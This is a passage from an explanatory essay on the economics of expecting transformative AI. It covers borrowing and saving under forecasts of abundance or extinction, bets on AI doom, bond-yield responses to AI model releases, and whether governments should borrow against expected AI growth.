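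With the fixed loan, the same news would have helped the borrower. Once safe investments paid 12 percent, they could have covered the whole debt by setting aside about $6,000. A person who expects others to come to share their view of AI should therefore want a long loan at a fixed rate.

### Betting on the end of the world

In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control had not ended the world by the start of 2030. Caplan had to pay first because Yudkowsky could not collect if the world ended.

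The bet in Caplan (2017) is a $100 loan that the borrower repays double after 13 years, but only if the world survives. Those terms imply a real interest rate of about 5.5 percent, and Caplan called the deal primarily a bet that real rates would stay below that level. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage if the world ended, either.

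Sumner's question is a good one, because an ordinary 13-year loan at 5.5 percent would have given Yudkowsky the same deal as the bet, with $100 at the start and $200 to repay only if people survived. If a bank had offered him 4 percent, he should have borrowed from the bank instead, whatever he thought about AI. The price of such a bet is therefore weak evidence of how likely either person thinks extinction is, unless the pessimist has no cheaper way to borrow.

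Another commenter raised credit risk, asking whether Yudkowsky would still be able and willing to pay in 2030. If he dies, the terms pass the debt to his main heir, provided that person inherits more than $200 from him. Yudkowsky owes the money if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, even if AI has ruined everyone.

Yudkowsky also warned against reading much into the bet. He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he joked about using Caplan's record to keep the world intact until 2030.

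The interest rate was much higher in 2026, when Caplan made a similar deal with Greg Colbourn, who also fears extinction. Colbourn received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the start of 2030 (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). Doubling the debt in less than four years implies a real rate of more than 19 percent a year. Someone with a steady income and an even chance of extinction by then would only break even, because the expected repayment is $250. Borrowing $250 for four years at a real rate of 10 percent would leave a debt of about $366. But a public bet attracts attention, which may be worth the extra interest to someone campaigning about AI risk.

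A third bet groups abundance and disaster together, as the argument for borrowing does. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan writes that Karnofsky suspects AI will change the world economy dramatically but is unsure whether for better or worse. Caplan expects no dramatic change in either direction any time soon. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if one of several dramatic changes, such as a roughly fourfold increase in world output, happens by the end of 2044.

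Receiving $5,000 after the change is an awkward way to profit from such a forecast. If Karnofsky's own consumption also rose fourfold, then with η = 2 the $5,000 would be worth only about as much to him as $310 is today. A loan provides the money before the change, when it is most useful.

### Bond yields after new AI models

These bets involve a few people and small sums. The US government bond market gives better evidence of lenders' beliefs, and Andrews and Farboodi studied what happens there when companies release new AI models.

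The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 dates from November 2022 to December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. For each date, they tracked the yields on ordinary Treasury bonds and on inflation-protected ones (TIPS), whose yields directly measure real interest rates. If AI progress made investors expect riches or extinction, and nothing else changed, yields should have risen.

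Treasury yields fell instead. At some maturities, the average decline was more than 0.1 percentage points and lasted at least six weeks after a model's release. Most of the decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Outside experts had early access to some of the models, so news may have leaked.

Bond yields move every day for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi ran two tests of how often chance alone would produce falls this large. The first compared the results for the real release dates with those for 5,000 sets of random dates, keeping the number of dates in each year the same. The second kept the release dates fixed and shifted the whole history of yields forwards and backwards by up to 199 trading days. The second test allows for companies timing their releases in response to one another, but it needs later yield data, so it leaves out releases after early July 2025.

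They also divided the releases using Metaculus forecasts of when the first general AI system will arrive. The median forecast moved closer around 17 of the releases and further away around 13. The next table gives the probability of seeing changes at least as extreme by chance, after correcting for the number of different bonds they tested:

| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
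|---|---|---|---|
| All | Random dates | 3.9% | 13.2% |
| All | Shifted yields | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| AGI forecast moved closer | Random dates | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| AGI forecast moved closer | Shifted yields | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| AGI forecast moved away | Random dates | 97.6% | 74.4% |
| AGI forecast moved away | Shifted yields | 100% | 100% |

The evidence for releases that brought the forecast closer is fairly strong over the shorter period but weaker over the longer one. There is no sign of an effect for the other 13 releases. A third test ranked the releases by how far yields and forecasts moved. Its results were also weaker over the longer period, when the correlation for 20-year Treasury bonds was 0.17, compared with 0.59 over the shorter one.

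Andrews and Farboodi checked several other explanations for the falls after the 17 encouraging releases. They still found falls when they removed any one, two or three dates, though some removals made the result statistically insignificant. They also found falls in each year from 2023 to 2025, and after controlling for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. The S&P 500 and the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia barely responded.

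### Why good news about AI might lower yields

The simplest model of the bond market treats everyone as one typical investor. In that model, yields fall if the investor expects slower growth, or thinks extinction and unlimited wealth have become less likely. Greater uncertainty could also lower yields, but Andrews and Farboodi found that it explained little of the change in yields.

Both remaining explanations are hard to believe. Added up over 30 releases, the falls would mean that investors cut their forecast of annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 2.9 points. For the second cut, they must have started with an estimate of at least 2.9 percent, unless other news kept raising it between releases. The real yield on 30-year government debt was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022. A 2.9 percent yearly chance that repayment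 would be worthless should by itself have pushed the yield well above that, unless a strong desire for precautionary saving held it down.

Long-dated ordinary bonds also became more expensive compared with inflation-protected ones. A change in the chance that repayment will be worthless can't explain this shift, but investors may have lowered their forecasts of long-run inflation.

Other explanations are consistent with investors expecting faster growth. The gains from AI might go to wealthy people who save much of what they receive, as Ricardo Caballero argues, or the investors who buy safe bonds might fear being left behind, as in Maresca's model. Faster growth might also improve public finances and make government debt safer. In that case, the price of insurance against a US government default should have fallen around the releases, but it showed no strong pattern.

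Business investment should work in the opposite direction, since companies that expect AI to be profitable have a reason to borrow and build. But when investments are hard to reverse, a company that expects much better technology soon may put off buying equipment and keep its money in bonds in the meantime.

None of these explanations accounts for why yields did not rise after the 13 disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that those releases weren't really bad news. On another Metaculus question, the estimated probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the disappointing releases and 1.3 points around the encouraging ones.

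The falls in interest rates made borrowing slightly cheaper for someone who expects AI abundance or doom. A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the rate on a $10,000 loan saves about $140 over ten years. That saving is hardly a reason to borrow, but lenders were not charging more because of the releases.

### Open models and the opposite result

Most of the models in that study are closed, meaning that the company does not release the model's weights (its internal numbers). *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Its sample contains 24 closed and 23 open releases between late 2022 and August 2025.

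Yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the typical closed release, as Andrews and Farboodi had found, but rose by about the same amount around the typical open release. Across both kinds of release, the change was close to zero.

That makes the simple explanations less convincing. Open and closed models use similar technology, and forecasts of when AGI will arrive shifted by similar amounts around both. If bond investors cared only about how fast AI was advancing, it is hard to see why an open release would have the opposite effect. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference by model quality or by whether the AGI forecast moved closer or further away. The result about forecasts is hard to reconcile with the pattern in the table above, though the two studies used different sets of releases.

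Who benefits from the technology may matter more. A closed model might direct profits to a few companies, while an open one lets many firms build their own systems, perhaps with borrowed money. Or the release dates might coincide with other market news by chance. The increases around open releases were harder to distinguish from the general trend than the falls around closed ones, and Björkegren stresses that the data are limited.

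Evidence from a longer period gives another reason for caution. Estimates of the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that prevails once temporary shocks have passed, have risen by about a percentage point since 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch, who call this rise a puzzle, tried to explain it by adding up the changes in four such estimates during three-day periods around AI releases. The estimates fell by a total of between 0.23 and 0.35 points. News about government budgets accounted for about a fifth of the overall rise, and news from Federal Reserve meetings for none of it.

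### Real yields in late 2026

Interest rates have risen a great deal since the period those studies cover. *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the real yield on 10-year US government debt was 2.91 percent on December 2, 2026, up 1.06 percentage points from a year earlier. *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026) reported 2.95 percent a few days later. Real borrowing costs across major economies had reached their highest level in more than a decade by August, according to *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026).

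Chow and colleagues' theory predicts higher real rates when investors start to expect transformative AI. But there are at least three other, more ordinary explanations, which Ma (2026) sets out in *The market bloodbath just exposed Wall Street's true fears about U.S. debt*. The war with Iran raised oil prices and led investors to expect the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. AI companies have been borrowing heavily to build data centres. And the US government ran a deficit of $1.99 trillion in the 2026 fiscal year.

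Inflation can't easily explain all of the rise in real yields, which exclude expected inflation. In June, Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* quoted Barclays strategist Jonathan Hill, who noted that real yields had risen while expected inflation stayed fairly contained. Hill thought this was consistent with an AI investment boom that raises demand for capital now and may hold prices down later. The same article ranked Federal Reserve policy, inflation data and government deficits above AI borrowing.

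The best direct evidence on AI borrowing comes from AMRO, an economic research organisation for East and Southeast Asia. Its economists studied 14 bond sales announced by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle between January 2023 and October 2026. On announcement days, 10-year real yields rose by about 0.031 points more than on other days, according to Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026). If all those increases had lasted, they would add up to about 0.43 points over nearly four years, less than half of the rise in the past year. The true effect could be larger, because investors often know about a big sale before it is announced.

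Big Tech's bonds compete with the government's for the same buyers. Corporate borrowing costs have not risen much compared with the government's, so investors seem to be demanding higher yields from both. Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* cites Yardeni Research's conclusion that AI is crowding out government debt.

Robin Brooks, an economist at the Brookings Institution, disagrees and blames growing public debt for high long-term yields. In early November, AI shares fell sharply after the midterm elections as investors worried about tighter rules for data centres. If AI investment had been keeping long-term yields high, they should have fallen too, but Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, found essentially no effect.

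One week is a short test, though. A jobs report at about the same time showed hiring at more than twice the expected level, which would normally push yields up and could have hidden a fall. The companies may also have seen no reason to cancel building plans after a few bad days in the stock market.

Neither side of this dispute is talking about households that save less because they expect to be rich or dead. A company that borrows to build a data centre raises interest rates even if nobody has changed their plans for retirement. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, gives the household argument some support in a speech quoted by Christensen and Rudebusch. He says AI could raise interest rates partly because households that expect higher wages will save less. By contrast, the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, expects AI to reduce costs so much that the Fed can keep rates lower for some time without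 causing inflation.

The level of interest rates matters more to a borrower than why they rose. In the main case of Chow and colleagues' model, AI adds about three percentage points to the 30-year real rate. The 10-year rate rose only about a third as much over the past year, and neither side attributes all of that rise to AI. Lenders may therefore still charge less than a believer in transformative AI would pay. But a household that pays three points more than the government now faces a real rate of about 5.9 percent, which is the break-even rate in that main case, so it would gain nothing from the loan.

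### Whether people save less when they expect less future

The theory depends on people changing their plans when they expect to be richer or to die sooner, and there is some evidence that they do. Chow and colleagues compared countries and found that medium-term real interest rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth and where growth later turns out to be faster. Earlier research had found a weak or negative relationship, but Andrews and Farboodi point out that those studies used shorter-term rates, different measures of inflation, or both. These comparisons involve ordinary growth, so applying them to growth of 30 percent a year means extrapolating well beyond the data.

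Research on AIDS treatment offers evidence about how expecting a shorter or longer life affects saving. In *The Impact of AIDS Treatment on Savings and Human Capital Investment in Malawi* (2018), Victoria Baranov and Hans-Peter Kohler found that people saved more and spent more on their children's education when treatment became available nearby. Most of the people in the study did not have HIV, which suggests that many were responding to the prospect of a longer life rather than to better health.

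Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey's 2013 paper, *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, studies people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder. It compares people who started with the same risk and then learned whether they carried the mutation. Those with the mutation completed less education and job training. Some learned they had it from early symptoms, so the illness itself may account for part of the difference.

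Both studies support the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see. However, a patient with Huntington's disease has a diagnosis and may have watched a parent die of the disease. A forecast of extinction from AI is much less certain, and friends and colleagues may think it absurd. And education is an investment, so someone who gets less of it wouldn't necessarily borrow for a holiday.

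Much of the evidence for AI is anecdotal. In online discussions among people worried about AI, one writer recalls an alignment researcher whose colleagues all paid the minimum into their pensions because they doubted they would need them. Others, including some who work on preventing catastrophe, say they still contribute. People who have changed their plans are more likely to write about it, so we can't tell from such stories how common the behaviour is.

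Caplan has never met anyone who expects AI doom and claims to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, he takes this as a sign that people who expect doom don't take their own view seriously.

A person could sincerely fear AI and still take out nothing larger than a car loan. Suppose someone sees an even chance of extinction within four years and otherwise expects a steady income. They can borrow at a real rate of 10 percent and would repay the loan from their income over the following four years. The best loan is about half a year's income if η = 1 and about three months' income if η = 2. Many banks wouldn't lend that much without collateral, and anyone who thinks extinction is less likely should borrow less. But if someone claims that extinction is almost certain and doesn't change their savings, spending or work at all, Caplan's suspicion is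 more reasonable.

Saving less is easier than borrowing, and some people who expect AI soon have a rule of thumb for it. They multiply the normal amount of saving by the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by retirement. Someone who puts that chance at 50 percent would save half as much as normal, which is probably too little. For a person with no other pension, equally long periods of work and retirement, and no return on savings, the best amount at that chance is 67 percent of normal with η = 1 and 83 percent with η = 2. The more someone dislikes being poor (the higher their η), the less an AI forecast should change their saving.

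Employer contributions strengthen the case for keeping a pension. In the earlier retirement example, the chance of extinction or Musk's abundance would have to be at least 83 percent to justify giving up saving. If an employer adds 50 cents to every dollar, that threshold rises to 89 percent. With η = 1, it rises from 66 to 78 percent.

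## Can a government rely on the argument, and who pays if it is wrong?

A worker who gives up a pension because of a mistaken forecast bears the loss in old age, but a government that borrows on the same forecast can leave much of the repayment to people who are now children or not yet born. Some officials already count on growth to deal with public debt. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Can AI Help the U.S. 'Grow' Its Way Out of Debt?*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a recent Group of 20 meeting that the only way out of the world's debts is to grow.

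### How growth and interest rates move the debt

Economists compare a government's debt with GDP because a larger economy can support a larger debt. Interest increases the debt, while economic growth increases GDP. The debt also grows when government spending, excluding interest payments, exceeds revenue. Economists call this shortfall the primary deficit.

Let d be debt as a share of GDP, p the primary deficit as a share of GDP, r the real interest rate on the debt and g the growth rate of the whole economy. Over one year,

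change in d ≈ (r − g) × d + p

Suppose debt equals 100 percent of GDP, the interest rate is 2.5 percent, growth is 2 percent and the primary deficit is 2 percent of GDP. The debt ratio then rises by 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 percentage points a year. To stop the rise through growth alone, the economy would have to grow at 4.5 percent while the interest rate stayed at 2.5 percent.

If growth exceeds the interest rate and there is no primary deficit, the government can repay old lenders with money from new ones forever, and the debt will shrink relative to the economy. Ball and Mankiw, in *What Do Budget Deficits Do?*, found that US GDP grew by an average of 5.9 percent a year between 1871 and 1992, before subtracting inflation, while the government paid 4 percent interest on its debt. At those rates, the debt ratio would halve in about 38 years without a tax increase.

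The United States now has a large primary deficit and can't count on such a favourable gap between interest rates and growth. Mankiw (2025), in *17th Annual Martin Feldstein Lecture, 2025*, puts the primary deficit at about 3 percent of GDP and assumes that the interest rate will exceed growth by one point. Stabilising the debt would then take a fiscal adjustment of 4 percent of GDP a year, equivalent to a 14 percent increase in all US tax revenue. Mankiw thinks an AI boom could close this shortfall but that a government would be imprudent to assume one.

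Growth also helps less if it raises interest rates. Under the formula r = ρ + δ + ηg, one extra point of expected growth per person adds one point to the interest rate if η is 1, so r − g doesn't change. If η is 1.5, r − g worsens by half a point. The government still gains for a while because much of its existing debt is at the old rate, and it may also gain from higher tax revenue.

Expecting either abundance or extinction can give a household a reason to borrow now, but fear of extinction is worse for public finances. If lenders come to expect a 1 percent chance of extinction each year, the formula adds one percentage point to the interest rate and nothing to growth. A government with debt of 100 percent of GDP would eventually pay an extra 1 percent of GDP a year in interest for as long as people survived, without the extra income that abundance would bring.

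### What half a point of extra growth would do

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget forecasts for Congress, expects US federal debt to rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in three decades. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) adapted the CBO's methods to estimate the effects of AI adding half a percentage point to annual productivity growth. GDP would be 5 percent higher after ten years and 16 percent higher after thirty. Debt would still rise, but to 136 percent of GDP instead of 175 percent.

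Only 2 of those 39 points come from higher revenue relative to GDP. Another 7 come from existing debt shrinking relative to a larger economy, after allowing for higher interest rates. The other 30 come from government spending growing more slowly than incomes.

Social Security, the public pension, shows how this happens. A new retiree's pension depends on past wages, so it reflects productivity growth. After that it rises only with prices, so the retiree falls behind people who are still working. In the projection, discretionary spending also falls, from 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025 to 4.5 percent in 2056. Congress sets this spending each year, and it pays for defence, research and roads.

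Congress might not allow that. Apart from the largest benefit programmes, federal spending has stayed roughly stable relative to GDP for decades, and so has revenue. Dynan and colleagues therefore call the improvement "at least partly illusory". If spending kept pace with the economy, most of the 39 points would disappear. They also note that the median American's income has risen by more than 50 percent in half a century, yet there is still little public support for higher taxes or lower benefits, so richer voters may be no more willing to pay off a debt.

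The result also depends on who receives the new income:

| Extra productivity growth per year | Who receives the extra income | Reduction in debt after 30 years (percent of GDP) | Resulting debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | Everyone, in proportion to income | 39 | 136% |
| 0.5 points | Workers and owners in the richest fifth | 49 | 126% |
| 1 point | Workers and owners in the richest fifth | 94 | 81% |
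| 1 point | Only owners of capital in the richest fifth | 49 | 126% |

Inequality helps the budget at first because the government taxes rich households at a higher average rate, 25.9 percent against 20.6 percent for all households. But Dynan and colleagues assume an effective rate of only about 15 percent if the income goes entirely to capital. In that case, twice the growth reduces the debt by no more than before. None of these figures includes new help for people who lose their jobs.

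### Why a planner's model does not set the deficit

The Ramsey rule seems to offer the government an answer based on how much richer AI will make people. If they will be much richer, a planner who cares about everyone's wellbeing might want the present generation to share in the gains by saving less. The strength of this preference depends on η, which measures how much the planner wants to even out consumption over time. If η is low, the planner might prefer people to save more, because investments in a fast-growing economy could earn high returns.

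Even a planner who wants less saving may not want a larger deficit, because the model concerns national saving, which combines the saving of households, businesses and governments. Suppose the country saves 18 percent of its income, which is the right amount without AI, and the prospect of AI lowers the right amount to 16 percent. If households and businesses don't react, the government should borrow an extra 2 percent of national income. If they react by cutting their saving by 3 percent of national income, the government should reduce its borrowing by 1 percent of national income.

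The country may also have been saving the wrong amount before. If it was saving 15 percent when it should have been saving 18, reaching the new target of 16 requires a smaller deficit even if nobody else changes their plans. Dynan and colleagues conclude that policymakers can't use the model to determine whether AI justifies larger or smaller deficits, and they favour policies that would be useful under several outcomes.

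### How much of the gain could disappear

Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, consider a much larger productivity boom over a shorter period. A once-in-a-generation boom could reduce the annual federal deficit, including interest, from about 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent.

They then add five effects that an AI boom might have. Medical breakthroughs might help people live longer and draw pensions for more years. Income might shift from wages to capital, which is taxed more lightly, and more people might leave work and need support. Interest rates could rise, and an AI arms race could increase defence spending. Together these effects could cancel more than half of the improvement and leave the deficit above 4 percent of GDP.

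Job losses and support for displaced workers could use up much of the fiscal gain from AI. The Budget Lab at Yale modelled a surge in which productivity grows by 2.5 percent a year for five years. If workers keep their jobs or find new ones, debt in 2035 is about 100 percent of GDP, compared with 118 percent without the surge. If many people leave the labour force and each receives $5,500 a year, debt is 108 percent. If each receives $42,000 a year, about the average value of retirement benefits, it is 112 percent, and about two-thirds of the gain is lost (Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook*).

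The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) uses a more pessimistic budget projection. It calculates that an extra percentage point of productivity growth would bring in $834 billion a year by 2036, or 1.8 percent of GDP, which would cover only a fifth of the $4.4 trillion deficit it projects under current policies.

### Lenders have already made the bet

People who own government bonds also gain from an AI boom. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Lustig, Kung and Paron treat the value of the debt as the present value of future primary surpluses (revenue minus non-interest spending). When growth changes, spending changes by only about eight cents for each dollar change in revenue. Faster growth therefore makes the government better able to repay, and they estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt.

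If they are right, good news about AI could lower bond yields. Andrews and Farboodi's study of model releases found that yields fell, but the price of insurance against a US default gave this explanation little support.

Lustig and colleagues find that half a point of extra growth lowers debt in 2055 from 172 percent of GDP to about 124 percent, a reduction of 48 points. Dynan and colleagues estimate a reduction of 39 points. Much of the difference probably comes from spending, because Lustig and colleagues assume no automatic link between growth and spending on health programmes or discretionary spending.

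Estimates also differ in how quickly revenue rises with GDP. Lustig and colleagues mostly use an elasticity of 1.07, meaning that 1 percent more GDP brings 1.07 percent more revenue, but their post also gives the figure as 1.53. Dynan and colleagues' numbers imply about 1.05. *The silent wager* (Bales, 2026) uses 1.53, holds interest rates fixed, and finds that only 0.4 points of extra growth lowers debt by 46 points over 30 years. Both assumptions probably make that estimate too optimistic.

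Lustig and colleagues value the surpluses expected over the next 30 years at minus $12.5 trillion. The debt's $32 trillion market value therefore depends on a budget correction after 2055. AI growth could supply part of that correction, unless Congress first uses the money for tax cuts or new spending. In 2001 and 2003, Congress passed tax cuts that helped use up the surpluses from the 1990s technology boom.

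A government that borrows more now because it expects AI growth would be spending the windfall before it arrives. The same windfall can't both make the existing debt safe and pay for new borrowing. In Dynan and colleagues' main case, it doesn't cover even the existing budget, since debt still rises by 35 percent of GDP.

### A boom in another country

A government can also be right about AI and still end up worse off for having borrowed if the growth happens in other countries. Lenders can move money between countries, so an American boom could raise interest rates in Europe even if European productivity didn't improve.

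Silicon Continent's *r without g* applies this to work by the economists Adrien Auclert, Hannes Malmberg, Matthew Rognlie and Ludwig Straub. They estimate that the slowdown in productivity growth since the 1950s lowered US interest rates by about 1.2 percentage points, so a full reversal might raise rates by the same amount. A one-point rise would eventually cost France about 1 percent of GDP a year and Italy about 1.3 percent, since their debts are larger than their economies. A French or Italian government that borrowed in expectation of an AI boom would need the boom to raise its own taxpayers' incomes.

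### Baker's argument about bubbles and booms

In *The AI Bubble and Government Debt* (2026), the economist Dean Baker makes a version of the argument that both extremes favour borrowing, with a crash in place of extinction. He thinks that debt is not much of a worry whether an AI bubble is about to burst or an AI boom will transform the economy.

If the bubble bursts, spending on AI equipment could fall by 1.6 percent of GDP. Share prices could fall by 20 to 30 percent, and shareholders, having lost wealth, would cut their consumption by another 1.5 to 2.2 percent of GDP. Unemployment might rise by 2 to 3 points. Baker expects people to care far more about jobs than about the deficit then. He also expects the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates sharply, which would lower the cost of servicing the debt.

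Baker reasons that unless there is a bubble, today's share prices make sense only if growth is about to speed up. An extra percentage point of growth a year would add $4 trillion to GDP by 2036, or about $30,000 per household. Running deficits of $2 trillion a year instead of $1 trillion would add $10 trillion to the debt over the decade and $350 to $400 billion to the yearly interest bill. Baker asks whether anyone would give up $4 trillion of income to avoid $400 billion of interest.

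Baker compares a boom with large deficits to ordinary growth with small ones. Nobody would choose the second, but the deficits don't cause the boom, so a government has to compare large and small deficits in the same future. The extra interest from large deficits comes to about $3,000 a year per household. After a boom, households would pay it out of $30,000 of unexpected income. Without a boom, they would owe nearly as much and have no unexpected income.

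The government would collect only part of the extra $4 trillion, about $820 billion at the average federal tax rate of 20.6 percent, and the extra interest would take nearly half of that. If the new income went to capital and the government collected only 15 percent, the interest would take two-thirds of the revenue. Growth might also raise interest rates by a percentage point, which would eventually cost about another $500 billion a year on a total debt of about $50 trillion. The country would still be much richer, but the government might have to raise tax rates to benefit.

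Baker's two cases also leave out several possible outcomes. AI companies could justify their share prices by taking income that now goes to workers, even if growth doesn't speed up much. AI could raise productivity but put many people out of work, as in the Budget Lab's less favourable cases, where debt keeps rising. Or the technology could disappoint gradually, without a crash large enough to bring interest rates down.

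Even in a crash, interest rates might not be low. Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, argues that investors now pay a smaller premium for the safety of US government bonds, and that they sell the bonds when there is bad news about the budget. A crash would bring such news, because tax revenue would fall while more people needed help. When AI shares fell sharply after the midterm elections, Brooks found essentially no fall in long-term yields.

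Baker is right that cutting the deficit during a severe recession would be a mistake. That is a reason to keep debt low beforehand, so the government can borrow freely when people have lost their jobs.

### The deficit gamble

In *The Deficit Gamble*, Ball, Elmendorf and Mankiw (1998) studied a government that runs a temporary deficit and then rolls over the debt forever. The history of US interest rates and growth suggests this would probably work. In their model, a successful rollover can make every generation better off, because the first generation receives the money and no later generation has to pay it back. Ball and colleagues still don't conclude that deficits are good policy, because the rollover has a small probability of failing.

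If a government borrows on this argument and the argument proves wrong, the people alive at the time bear the loss. Mankiw (2022), in *Government Debt and Capital Accumulation in an Era of Low Interest Rates*, explains that they face a default or higher taxes when growth has been extraordinarily low and they can least afford either. He compares the policy to cancelling fire insurance, which saves a homeowner money in every year without a fire.

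An example shows how uneven the burden can be. Suppose the government borrows $1 per citizen, hands it out and rolls over the debt for 30 years, after which taxpayers repay everything. Let η be 2, let a dollar today be worth 1, and assume that lenders charge more if they become nervous about a weak economy:

| Future | Yearly growth | Real interest rate | Income after 30 years (today = 1) | Amount owed | Pain of repaying |
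|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI boom | 6% | 4% | 5.7 | $3.24 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary growth | 2% | 1.5% | 1.8 | $1.56 | 0.48 |
| Stagnation | 0.5% | 3% | 1.2 | $2.43 | 1.80 |
| Decline | −0.7% | 3% | 0.8 | $2.43 | 3.70 |

Repaying the debt hurts people in the declining economy 37 times as much as people in the AI boom, who owe the most money but barely notice it.

If the four futures have probabilities of 20, 60, 15 and 5 percent, the expected pain is 0.76. That is less than the benefit of 1 today, so a small loan is worthwhile. If the boom's 20 percent is moved to ordinary growth, the expected pain rises only to 0.84. Most of the case for borrowing therefore comes from the ordinary growth that governments have relied on for generations, and AI adds only a little.

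If AI also raised the chance of decline from 5 to 15 percent, and made ordinary growth less likely by the same amount, the expected pain would be 1.08 and the government should not borrow. As with households, a modest chance of a bad outcome can outweigh a larger chance of riches. These numbers would change if repayments depended on the size of the economy, but for most government debt they don't.

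A successful rollover still may not leave everyone better off. Brumm, Feng and colleagues (2021) find in *When Interest Rates Go Low, Should Public Debt Go High?* that, under realistic assumptions, deficits can't make all generations better off even when the government's borrowing rate is usually below the growth rate.

### What a country loses by owing money to itself

When a government taxes people in 2056 to pay interest on its domestic debt, others in the same country receive the money that year. The payment doesn't by itself make the country poorer, which is why people sometimes call domestic debt harmless, but it can be unfair, especially if workers pay the taxes and wealthy families own the bonds.

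Later generations lose mainly because government borrowing reduces investment. If a saver puts $1,000 into a government bond and the government uses the money for a tax cut that people spend, that $1,000 doesn't fund a factory or a power station. Later workers then have less equipment and earn lower wages, while the owners of the remaining capital earn higher returns.

Ball and Mankiw estimated this loss by imagining a "debt fairy" who replaces every government bond overnight with machines and buildings of the same value. US debt was then about half of GDP, and a dollar of capital produced about 12 cents of output a year, so GDP would have risen by 6 percent. Their best guess of the actual loss was between 3 and 6 percent, because people probably save somewhat more when the government saves less. They calculated that a debt equal to a year's GDP, about what the United States has now, would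 double the loss to between 6 and 12 percent.

On the same assumptions, Baker's additional $10 trillion of debt would reduce annual output by between $600 billion and $1.2 trillion, before subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. That may well exceed the $400 billion of interest that Baker counts. The loss would be larger if AI made machines more productive.

If foreigners buy the bonds instead, domestic savers can still pay for the factory, but the country sends interest abroad. Ball and Mankiw therefore expect national income to fall by a similar amount in either case. The loss is smaller or disappears if the government invests the borrowed money well, for example in roads or research.

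Domestic debt can hurt later generations even if it doesn't lower investment. In an example by the economist Nick Rowe, discussed in The Money Illusion's *Magic tricks and linear thinking*, deficits reduce later generations' consumption even though total consumption each year stays the same. Suppose the government gives money to today's old people, who spend it, and raises the money by selling bonds to the young. The young consume less now, but get the money back in old age by selling the bonds to the next generation. This continues until a government pays off the debt by taxing the people who hold the bonds. The tax cancels out their repayment, so they never recover the consumption they gave up to buy the bonds.

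### Borrowing from richer successors

If later generations will be much richer, it can seem fair to ask them to pay for some of today's spending. Ball and Mankiw point out that people who want to reduce inequality should, by the same reasoning, welcome deficits, because deficits move money from richer future taxpayers to poorer present ones.

Prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, supports the same conclusion. If our successors are ten times richer and η is 2, a dollar is worth a hundred times as much to someone today as to one of them. A government that looked only at this comparison could take almost $100 from a successor to give $1 to someone alive now.

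The philosopher John Rawls set a different standard. As the magazine Prospect describes it, justice requires us to help later generations have enough resources to maintain just institutions, but not to make them richer than that. On this view too, people living after an AI boom would have little ground to complain about a moderate debt, though people living after a failed boom might have some.

Both arguments depend on who receives the money and who repays it. Suppose a government borrows to cut taxes for people with twice today's average income, and later repays the debt with a sales tax on workers who still earn today's average. If η is 2, a dollar is worth a quarter as much to the first group as to the second. The policy would have taken money from poorer people and given it to richer ones, even if average income had risen tenfold by then.

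Some people reject the comparison of incomes altogether. They may think that each generation should pay for the public services it uses, as drivers pay for roads through fuel taxes, or that parents should make sacrifices so their children can live better than they did. Mankiw adds in his lecture that parents can't legally leave their private debts to their children but can, as voters, leave them public debts. A parent who objects can save more and leave a larger inheritance, but that doesn't protect children whose parents save nothing.

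It is also unclear whether governments currently take too much from future generations. Shaviro (2012) argues that the future is too uncertain for anyone to say with confidence, and that the main harm from America's failure to control its debt is inefficiency. *Intergenerational Justice and Debt*, a chapter on the ethics of public borrowing, claims that states often do more injustice by borrowing too little than by borrowing too much. A government that closes schools to avoid debt may leave future generations worse off than one that borrows to keep them open. That defence covers only debt that pays for something lasting, so it doesn't justify borrowing for present consumption on the chance that AI will make everyone rich.

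### Successors who may never exist

The possibility of extinction also affects what is fair to future taxpayers. If there is a 20 percent chance that humanity will end before a debt falls due, there is only an 80 percent chance that anyone will have to repay it. A government that tries to do the most good on average should then count each dollar of future taxes as 80 cents, before any adjustment for how rich the taxpayers will be. Otherwise it might ask people today to make sacrifices for a generation that never exists.

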